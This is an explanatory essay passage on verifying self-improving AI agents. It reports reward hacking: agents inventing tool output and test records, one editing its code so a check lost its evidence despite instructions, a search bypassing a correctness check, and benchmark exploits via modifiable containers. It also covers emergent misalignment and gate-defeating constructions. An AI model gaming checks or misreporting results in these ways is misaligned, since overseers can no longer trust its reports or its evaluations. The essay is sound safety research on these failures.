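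After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Progress soon slowed in a version where the original agent made all the modifications. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system could recover from such changes because it kept an archive of earlier agents. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents.

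Much of the gain was real. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But some scores were inflated. The best agent for Polyglot solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search and only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce such a gap, even without reward hacking.

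Reward hacking did occur in a separate experiment. The agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which an agent invented a record of passing tests and later relied on it as real. Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix this problem, scoring each new version on whether a check found any invented output. One version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after two modifications without solving the problem. It changed its own code so that the check no longer received the evidence it looked for, despite an explicit instruction to leave that evidence alone.

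The agents could not see or edit the checking function, and hacking was more frequent in other runs where they could see it. But the function relied on records that the agents' own code produced, and the agents could change them. A trusted core therefore has to include both the verifier and the source of its evidence. Sakana AI credits the discovery of the hack to the archive, which let people trace every change.

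Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents they evolved, but they optimised for coding and did not report refusal rates. Those rates matter because the agents in the archive came to make several attempts and then choose among them, a method much like the one that preceded the collapse in refusals in AFlow.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not loosen its own gate, because its archive and its rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, describes several successors that also build on evolutionary search, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems that can modify the improvement procedure itself, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. Researchers could use such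 systems to test whether a gate loosens over time, which none of the experiments above could do.

### What one model passes to another

Once an improvement loop includes training, a flaw could spread through subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, even answering with phrases like "Purrfect!".

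Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. It mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, but this offers little protection in self-improvement, where a model often trains a closely related one. The effect also means that inspecting or filtering the training data may not be enough, so a gate needs to test the trained student as well.

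Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, other training methods may not carry the same risk. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the original GPT results hard to explain.

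Learning to cheat on one task can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers took a model that had not yet had safety training, gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, none of which the researchers had trained it to do.

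Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped. The model still cheated, but the broader misalignment largely disappeared, perhaps because the model no longer associated cheating with being a badly behaved model.

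The researchers chose environments they knew to be vulnerable and supplied the information about cheating, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal training. But it suggests that a hack like the Darwin Gödel Machine's could matter more in a loop that updates weights. The model behind that system never changed, so the hack stayed in one branch of the archive. If a loop trained its next model on high-scoring work that included such a hack, that model might learn a general tendency from it.

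### Limits of the evidence

These experiments most often measure safety by whether agents refuse harmful requests, which is only a small part of alignment. An agent could refuse every request for malware and still mislead its users or exceed its permissions. Shao and colleagues ran one small test of honesty, giving agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 18 tasks (60%) without stored memories and in 21 (70%) with them.

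The runs were also short. The coding agent had three rounds to build its memory, the colluding agents played three rounds, and the closed systems and SAHOO's longest revisions ran for 20. Runs this short cannot show whether a decline would continue, level off or reverse. In the tool-use experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 32.5% to 19.7% in two rounds, then rose to 25.5% by the fifth, so stopping after two rounds would have missed the partial recovery.

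Most of the models were small or date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers often chose settings where they expected problems. Some results point in the other direction, such as those from the automated alignment researchers that Anthropic built from Claude agents. None of the self-evolution experiments required changes to pass a safety test before being kept, so they show what can happen without such a test but not how much one would help.

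There is even less evidence on recovery. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey for which Chen and colleagues gathered 683 papers, found little work on whether removing a bad memory or skill also removes what the agent has derived from it. It also found little on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts adapting again.

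## What it means for a verifier to be unhackable

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got a perfect score from a checking function it could not edit, by removing the evidence that the function looked for. Whether that function was "unhackable" depends on the meaning of the word, which people use for four different properties:

- Tamper-proof: the system being judged cannot alter the verifier, the evidence it reads or the verdict it records.
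- Sound: the verifier never accepts a candidate that fails the specification.
- Adequate: the specification captures what the designers want.
- Manipulation-proof: the verdict depends on what a candidate does, not on how anyone presents it.

Suppose an improvement loop keeps revising a customer service agent, and a checker must block any version that pays a customer more than $100 without a manager's approval. If the checker writes its verdict to a file that a candidate version can overwrite, the candidate can change "fail" to "pass", however good the checker is. Moving the checker to a locked machine prevents that, but a checker that tries 1,000 sample conversations is not sound, because it will accept a version that overpays only in conversations it didn't try. A mathematical proof would cover every conversation, but if the specification limits each payment to $100, a version that sends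 $500 in five payments meets it, so the specification is inadequate. A language model that judges the agent by the agent's own summaries may accept an overpayment because a summary mentions an approval that never happened.

This last gate, the language model, is unsound too. It needs better evidence than the agent's own account, while the test suite would improve with more sample conversations. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Their system, *Veritas*, which writes verifiers automatically, therefore relies on a comparison of the database before and after the task wherever that can settle the question, and the agent's messages cannot override the result.

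A verifier can also be manipulation-proof without being sound, or sound without being manipulation-proof. A persuasive summary has no effect on a test suite, but the suite may lack the test that would catch a bad version. A very strict reviewer might never accept a bad version, yet reject good ones because their summaries are clumsy.

Whether a flaw in a verifier counts as a problem of soundness or of adequacy depends on what the designers choose as the specification. If the specification is "pass these tests", the test suite is sound, and any fault lies in the specification. If it is "fix the bug", the same suite is unsound whenever a wrong fix passes. A claim that a verifier is sound therefore means little unless it states the specification.

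### A formal definition

The gap between a score and what designers want has a mathematical theory. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, the proxy and the true one. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

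```
J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π')     and     J_true(π) > J_true(π')
```

A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same expected return when their expected true returns differ.

Take an agent that can respond to a software bug in three ways, with a proxy score that records only whether the tests pass afterwards:

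| Policy | True value | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the bug | 10 | 1 |
| Leave the bug and report it | 6 | 0 |
| Leave the bug and say nothing | 0 | 0 |

With only these three policies, the proxy is unhackable because the only way to raise the score is to switch to fixing the bug, which is also the best policy. The proxy gives reporting and silence the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

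The proxy becomes hackable once the agent can choose at random. A version that fixes half the bugs and leaves the rest unreported has an expected score of 0.5 and a true value of 5, while the version that reports every bug has a score of 0 and a true value of 6. The proxy therefore ranks the first version higher even though its true value is lower.

If the agent can choose only among the original three policies, any credit for reporting from 0 to 1 makes the proxy unhackable. Once the agent can randomise, only a credit of 0.6 does, because the proxy then equals the true reward divided by ten. With a credit of 0.5, fixing 55% of bugs and hiding the rest scores higher than reporting every bug, but is worth 5.5 instead of 6. With a credit of 0.7, reporting every bug scores higher than fixing 65% and hiding the rest, but is worth 6 instead of 6.5.

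Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may randomise) only in two trivial cases: it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. (Their abstract mentions only the second case.) The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Small changes in behaviour therefore change both expected rewards smoothly, and outside the two trivial cases, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid the problem, because such changes are still possible among them.

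If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

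This theorem offers designers limited help. Its proof finds the proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies tie, which requires knowing the true reward. The guarantee also covers only the policies in the set, and improvement loops are useful largely because they find policies that nobody listed in advance. For example, if a search finds a fourth way to deal with bugs, such as deleting the failing test, that scores 1 but has a true value of −10, the proxy in the table is hackable even without randomising.

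*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and instead compares the optimised policy with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines this alternative. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

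Suppose the reference is the current agent, which fixes 30% of bugs and reports the others. Its score is 0.3 and its true value is 7.2. Of the policies in the table, always fixing the bug has the highest score, and its true value is 10, so the proxy is not hackable in this weaker sense. But an improvement loop moves in steps and keeps intermediate versions. A version that fixes half the bugs and hides the rest raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5 while lowering the true value from 7.2 to 5, and a gate that relied on the score would accept it. The stricter definition covers this case because it applies whatever route optimisation takes.

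The stricter definition also counts errors that don't make a gate less safe. If a verifier accepts a version worth 6 and rejects one worth 9 because nobody could prove it safe, its verdict is a hackable proxy, even though it let nothing bad through. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that undervaluing good behaviour is usually less worrying than overvaluing bad behaviour, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment, which is close to the division of labour in a dual-loop design.

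### The verification hierarchy

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers and other feedback signals in four levels, from most to least reliable: proof checkers and other formal verifiers, tests and other feedback from running code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. The less reliable signals can cover a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues also report that stronger signals go with more successful self-improvement, but they noticed this pattern in the literature and did not measure it.

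Formal verifiers have been described as "sound by construction", so that a loop could run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement, but the software that implements a verifier can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the logic was sound but the program implementing it was not. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, failed to check certain parts of a definition that dropped out during an internal translation. A proof could use this gap to derive a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

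An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof, because of a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but the proof had passed an older version. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep them up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The two views are compatible. The incident shows that independence makes an attack harder, since the proof needed two separate bugs, but an attacker who can search for bugs in both programs might still succeed.

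AI now helps both to find flaws in verifiers and to build new ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three more soundness problems that AI testing had found. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean began to ship with four additional checkers in October. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. This guarantee still depends on the consistency of set theory and on the compiler that turns the checker into a running program. A version in another programming language reduces the compiler risk, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

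Tests are easier to write than proofs, but they can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and flagged 61% because the tests might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that survived the screening. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. An exploit that solved no tasks also scored 100% on three coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify and relied on the output. Fixing both problems would have required better tests as well as a locked container.

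Learned judges can assess work that no program can test, such as an essay or a research proposal. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which language models agreed with human judges about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves. An improvement loop can exploit all three preferences without making the work better. In another study they cite, twelve frontier models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were systematically too optimistic compared with human reviewers.

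At the lowest level, the model supplies its own feedback. Chen and colleagues review research that found that rewards tied to a model's confidence tend to reinforce the mistakes it is most confident in. They also rely on DeVilling's *The Mirror Loop* (2025), in which three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revised their own answers over ten rounds. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model got one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

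DeVilling measured how much of the text changed between rounds, on a scale where 0 means no change. Without the check, the average change fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, while accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, change rose 28%, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth.

The rise shows only that the models rewrote more, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as renewed progress. A correction, a new mistake and a copied-in fact would all raise the measure. The flat accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that these models gained little from reviewing their own work without outside information. They were small models from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

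### Evaluators that evolutionary search has exploited

Evolutionary search has exploited evaluators for decades, at first without language models. Around 1983, Eurisko, a program that evolved its own problem-solving rules, gave its highest rating to a rule that only claimed credit for the success of other rules. The programmers moved part of the code into a section that the rules could not modify, an early version of a trusted core. In another case, a test compared a program's output with the correct output stored in a file, and GenProg, which evolved repairs for faulty software, passed the test by deleting the file.

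In a 2011 experiment whose design resembled a dual loop, digital organisms evolved to get past an evaluator without altering it. The researchers wanted to keep out mutations that made the organisms reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, the software paused the simulation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and vetoed the mutation if the rate had risen. Organisms then evolved that stopped reproducing in the test environment. The researchers removed the cues that distinguished the test from the main simulation, but new organisms evolved that randomly stopped reproducing, and some of these passed the test by chance. The test was unsound because an organism's behaviour during the test did not determine its behaviour afterwards.

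Language models have made evolutionary search more capable but have not removed this weakness. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved faster code for graphics processors. Some of the reported speedups were false because the search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem after outside users pointed it out.

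Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve saw the same behaviour in their field, where exact checks are often possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the problem setup. Some loopholes came from using cheap, unreliable language models to judge results. Others came from checking a condition at only finitely many points when it had to hold everywhere.

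As an example of the second kind, suppose a solution must be positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at multiples of 0.001. The function cos(2000π*x*) equals 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes every check although it is negative on half the interval. A finer grid catches this function, but a function that oscillates faster can pass that grid too.

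A sound check needs a bound on how far the function can fall between the points. If the verifier can prove that the function's slope is never steeper than 10, the function can drop by at most 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 between a grid point and the nearest midpoint. Requiring a value above 0.005 at every grid point then guarantees that the function is positive everywhere. However, the check is not complete, because it will reject a function that is always positive but falls to 0.003 at one of the points.

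Even with an exact check, a person has to decide what to check. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Once the checker is right, the search can propose solutions using programs of any form, however strange.

### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

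Proof checkers make the difference between soundness and adequacy especially clear. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean has confirmed the proof by running the checker. Somebody still needs to read the statement of such a proof, even though people do not need to follow the argument.

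Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the post gives a plausible Lean version that covers all of Lean's natural numbers:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c, n:   if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem omits the requirement that a, b and c be positive. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is well-formed but false. No sound checker will accept a proof of it, but any checker should accept a disproof. A search told to settle the statement either way could return the zeros and receive a valid certificate that "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false.

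Mistakes that make a statement false tend to come to light because no proof is found, but a mistake that makes it weaker, and so easier to prove, can go unnoticed. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. According to the post, the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against an accidental error that makes the statement false, but much weaker evidence against an accidental simplification. A search rewarded for finding proofs would also favour simplified statements if it could influence the definitions.

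A correct certificate can also prove a different result from the one readers have in mind. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of the 722 mathematics papers it released in October 2026. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

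A formal proof can differ from the written one even when both reach the intended theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the proof in the paper. An AI translating an argument into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it may replace a faulty or unclear step with a different one that works. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore does not cast doubt on the theorem, but it means the Lean code does not verify the written proof.

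The same gap between a formal proof and its plain-language explanation could matter when a self-improving system needs approval for a change. The system might submit the change with a formal proof and an explanation of why the change is safe. The checker verifies only the proof, so designers who approve the change because the explanation convinced them are relying on something that nobody has verified.

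The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends precautions for checking them. In its strictest procedure, someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it and checks it again outside the sandbox. Comparator also confirms that the proof establishes the trusted statement, so the submitter cannot substitute an easier theorem.

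The manual also lists what users must still trust. The sandbox and Comparator's own code must resist tampering, and Lean's logic and kernel must be sound. The trusted statement must mean what its author intended, and its presentation must not mislead readers. It could mislead them because Lean lets imported libraries define new notation, which could give a familiar-looking line of mathematics an unfamiliar meaning.

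## What no automatic verifier can guarantee

Even if nobody can tamper with a verifier, its code has no bugs, and the specification states exactly what the designers want, an automatic gate cannot, in general, accept every real improvement and nothing else. Brian Moser and colleagues prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) and have formalized their three main theorems in Lean.

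They treat an agent as a program, which covers a model's weights together with the code that runs them. The current agent is *p*, and a proposed replacement is *q*. The true score J(*p*) measures how good an agent really is. It may be impossible to compute, because it can depend on everything the agent would ever do. The gate V(*p*, *q*) is a program that always stops, with the answer 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The specification is that *q* must be strictly better than *p*, so the two properties become:

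```
sound:      if V(p, q) = 1,      then J(q) > J(p)
complete:   if J(q) > J(p),      then V(p, q) = 1
```

### A candidate that defeats its own gate

The proof works with a very simple true score. Let J be 1 for a program that, when run on input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and let it be 0 for every other program. Take a current agent *p* that outputs 0, so J(*p*) = 0. For any gate V, there is a candidate that does this:

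```
program q, on input 0:
    run the gate V on (p, q)
    if V accepts q:   output 0
    if V rejects q:   output 1
```

The program refers to its own code, which looks circular. But a standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such programs exist, just as there are programs that print their own source code. The gate always stops, so *q* always stops too. That leaves two cases:

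- The gate accepts *q*. Then *q* outputs 0 and J(*q*) = 0, which is no better than *p*. The gate has accepted something that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- The gate rejects *q*. Then *q* outputs 1 and J(*q*) = 1, which is better than *p*. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The same construction works for more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a set of tasks, as long as the score depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and at least one program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the worse program if the gate accepts it and like the better one if the gate rejects it.

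Few real agents would contain a copy of their own gate. Moser and colleagues see such a candidate as the extreme case of a familiar problem, in which an agent learns to predict its reviewer from past verdicts and comments. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate harder to write, but it still exists, so the guarantee is still false. A gate that remembers earlier decisions has the same weakness, although a different candidate may defeat it each time its memory changes. The theorem is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often a real gate would fail.

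### Rice's theorem

Much of this follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs do, such as "outputs the square of its input", unless every program has that property or none does. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, can be easy to check. Once *p* is fixed, "better than *p*" is a property of what *q* does, so no gate can decide it for every *q*. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof also produces a specific candidate on which a given gate fails, and the same method gives further results about search.

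The difficulty also arises with programs that do not refer to themselves. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. A gate that could always recognise safe programs would therefore settle an open problem in mathematics. Testing does not help much, because mathematicians have already checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception.

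### Search and randomness

An improvement loop only needs to find one improvement when there is one, not to judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that can read the code of the proposal generator. The program must return a proposal that improves on *p* if the generator produces one, and must never return a proposal that does not improve on *p*.

This is impossible too. Suppose the generator first proposes a program *q* and then proposes only copies of *p*. *q* runs the search program, outputs 0 if the search returns *q*, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement. A copy of *p* is not an improvement either. If the search returns nothing, *q* outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement.

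Letting the gate flip coins and make occasional mistakes does not help. Suppose a randomised gate gave the right answer with probability at least two-thirds for every pair of programs. A deterministic program could run that gate on every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if it was at least one-half. This program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out. Randomness may still help in practice, because it can stop a proposer from predicting a particular verdict.

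The theorems apply only to procedures a computer can carry out alone, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person. People might do better, but the theorems are no evidence that they would.

### What time limits recover, and what they miss

The impossibility disappears if the designers limit how much the gate has to check. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most *T* steps, checks at most *B* proposals, and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one. The bounded score counts a success only if it comes within *T* steps. A search can then run every proposal and return the first whose bounded score beats the current agent's. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always stops, returns only candidates that raise the bounded score, and finds one whenever one exists within the budget.

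The self-referential candidate no longer works. Running the whole search inside itself would take more than *T* steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

Bounded checking can still take a very long time. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within *T* steps must itself take roughly *T* steps on some of them. In the worst case, no infallible inspection of the code is much faster than running the program in a sandbox. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 different states, and stepping through them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

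The guarantee also covers only the bounded score. Imagine an agent that faces 100 tasks, of which the gate tests 10. It starts by solving 5 of the tested tasks and all 90 of the untested ones. Each update gains one tested task and loses three untested ones:

| Updates accepted | Tested tasks solved | Untested tasks solved | Total solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| 1 | 6 | 87 | 93 |
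| 2 | 7 | 84 | 91 |
| 3 | 8 | 81 | 89 |
| 4 | 9 | 78 | 87 |
| 5 | 10 | 75 | 85 |

After five updates the test score has doubled, but the total has fallen from 95 to 85. The gate applied its standard correctly every time, since each update raised the test score, and no candidate tried to deceive it.

Moser and colleagues prove that such chains exist, using a time limit instead of untested tasks. Each update replaces slow correct answers with fast correct answers to fewer tasks. With ten tasks, the first agent solves all ten but too slowly to get any credit. After five updates, the agent solves only five tasks, but quickly enough to get credit for them, so its bounded score has risen from 0 to 5.

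They suggest using a small budget for routine checks and occasionally a larger one. In the example with 100 tasks, testing the agent on a random 20 of the usually untested tasks would have about a 53% chance of revealing a loss after one update and a 98% chance after five. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the improvement loop adapted to the schedule of larger checks.

### Soundness without completeness

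The first theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, but either property alone is easy to achieve. A gate that rejects every change is sound, and one that accepts every change is complete. For safety, designers can require soundness and then try to make the gate accept as many good changes as possible.

One way to do this is to require the proposer to supply a proof with each change. The gate then only has to check the proof, and that check always finishes. Proof-carrying code uses the same principle, since each program comes with a proof of its safety. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the checker does not have to prove its own reliability.

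Some good changes will never pass such a gate. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any sound gate, a safe program that the gate cannot certify. The program searches for evidence that the gate would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound gate cannot accept such evidence, because it would then certify a program that performs the forbidden operation. So the search never succeeds, the program never performs the operation, and the gate never certifies it. The program is only slightly longer than the gate's checking code. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

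Moser and colleagues prove that a gate that requires a proof of improvement misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every change that has a valid proof by going through all possible proofs in turn. But it cannot list every real improvement, because some old agents score 0 only because they run forever, and no general method can confirm that a program never stops. For the simple score used above, this obstacle disappears if the designers already know that the old agent scores 0, since a record of the run in which the new agent outputs 1 is a finite proof of its success.

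The drawbacks of requiring a proof therefore depend on the property. Pérez-Acle shows that finite evidence can identify every program with a property only if, for each such program, a finite record of its behaviour establishes the property. "Calls the audit system before its first write on input 0" meets this condition because nothing the program does later can undo it. No finite record can establish "never performs a forbidden operation", since the next step could always be a forbidden one. Pérez-Acle advises designers to write requirements that a finite record can establish where they can. But a program could call the audit system and cause harm afterwards, so a requirement that is easier to verify may also be a less adequate specification.

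### What caution costs

A verifier that misses infinitely many improvements could still be missing only a small fraction of them. To measure how often hard cases arise, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation within the first few steps. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but running it for 128 steps missed none.

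Pérez-Acle concludes that the problem is adversarial rather than typical-case. The candidates in an improvement loop fall between random programs and programs written to defeat the gate. Nobody has to intend an attack, because repeated selection favours whatever the gate accepts. The error rates for random programs therefore probably underestimate those for a self-improving system.

The same work measures how many safe programs are rejected by a crude but sound rule, which accepts a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Among all machines of a simple type, the rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. These machines are small enough for an exact algorithm to classify them all, so the rejections are due to the rule and not to a theoretical limit.

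*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) measures how much a safety guarantee restricts changes to a neural network. The method uses a safety margin *m*, which is the distance from the current behaviour to the nearest unsafe behaviour, and a constant *L*, which limits how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. Any change to the weights smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. With a margin of 0.5 and a constant of 10, for example, the verifier would accept every change smaller than 0.05.

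On GPT-2, a small language model, the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. Its guarantee holds only if the constants that Scrivens estimated, rather than proved, are correct. At that acceptance rate, the loop needs about 2.8 safe proposals for every one it keeps, which may be practical if proposals take little compute to generate. But the gate rejects changes because they are large, so the good changes it rejects may include the most valuable ones, such as a substantial round of retraining.

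Designers can reduce such losses because a gate only has to accept the safe programs they need, not every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gate can meet this requirement whenever some checkable set of programs includes everything it must accept and nothing it must refuse. Linux already uses a gate of this kind for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the operating system's core. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. If it rejects a safe program, the programmer may be able to rewrite the program in a form that passes, so what the program does is not always lost. Designers can also build the checker to fit the search, as they did for CryptOpt, which looks for faster cryptographic code.

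### Whether safety survives self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita reaches a much stronger conclusion, arguing that no general-purpose AI system can be certified to stay safe while it continues to modify itself. According to the paper, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified in this way.

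The argument begins with a system that does not change. Rice's theorem rules out an absolute verifier, meaning one that always gives the right answer for every system. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finite size of real hardware does not remove the problem, because checking one finite machine is possible in principle but can be infeasible, and checking all possible finite machines at once is impossible even in principle. The second claim rests on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But a dual-loop design needs a certificate only for each version it installs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular design is safe on hardware of any size, although no method can find such a proof for every design that is.

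The second part concerns whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next update. An update rule turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of keeping the same status after the update.

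Two of the theorem's assumptions fit self-improving systems poorly. One is that the update depends only on what the old program does. A real agent edits its code or weights, and two agents that behave identically but have different code could have quite different successors. The other is that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A dual-loop design with a sound gate never does this, because it keeps the old version whenever it cannot verify the new one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem's conclusion, though this also limits self-improvement.

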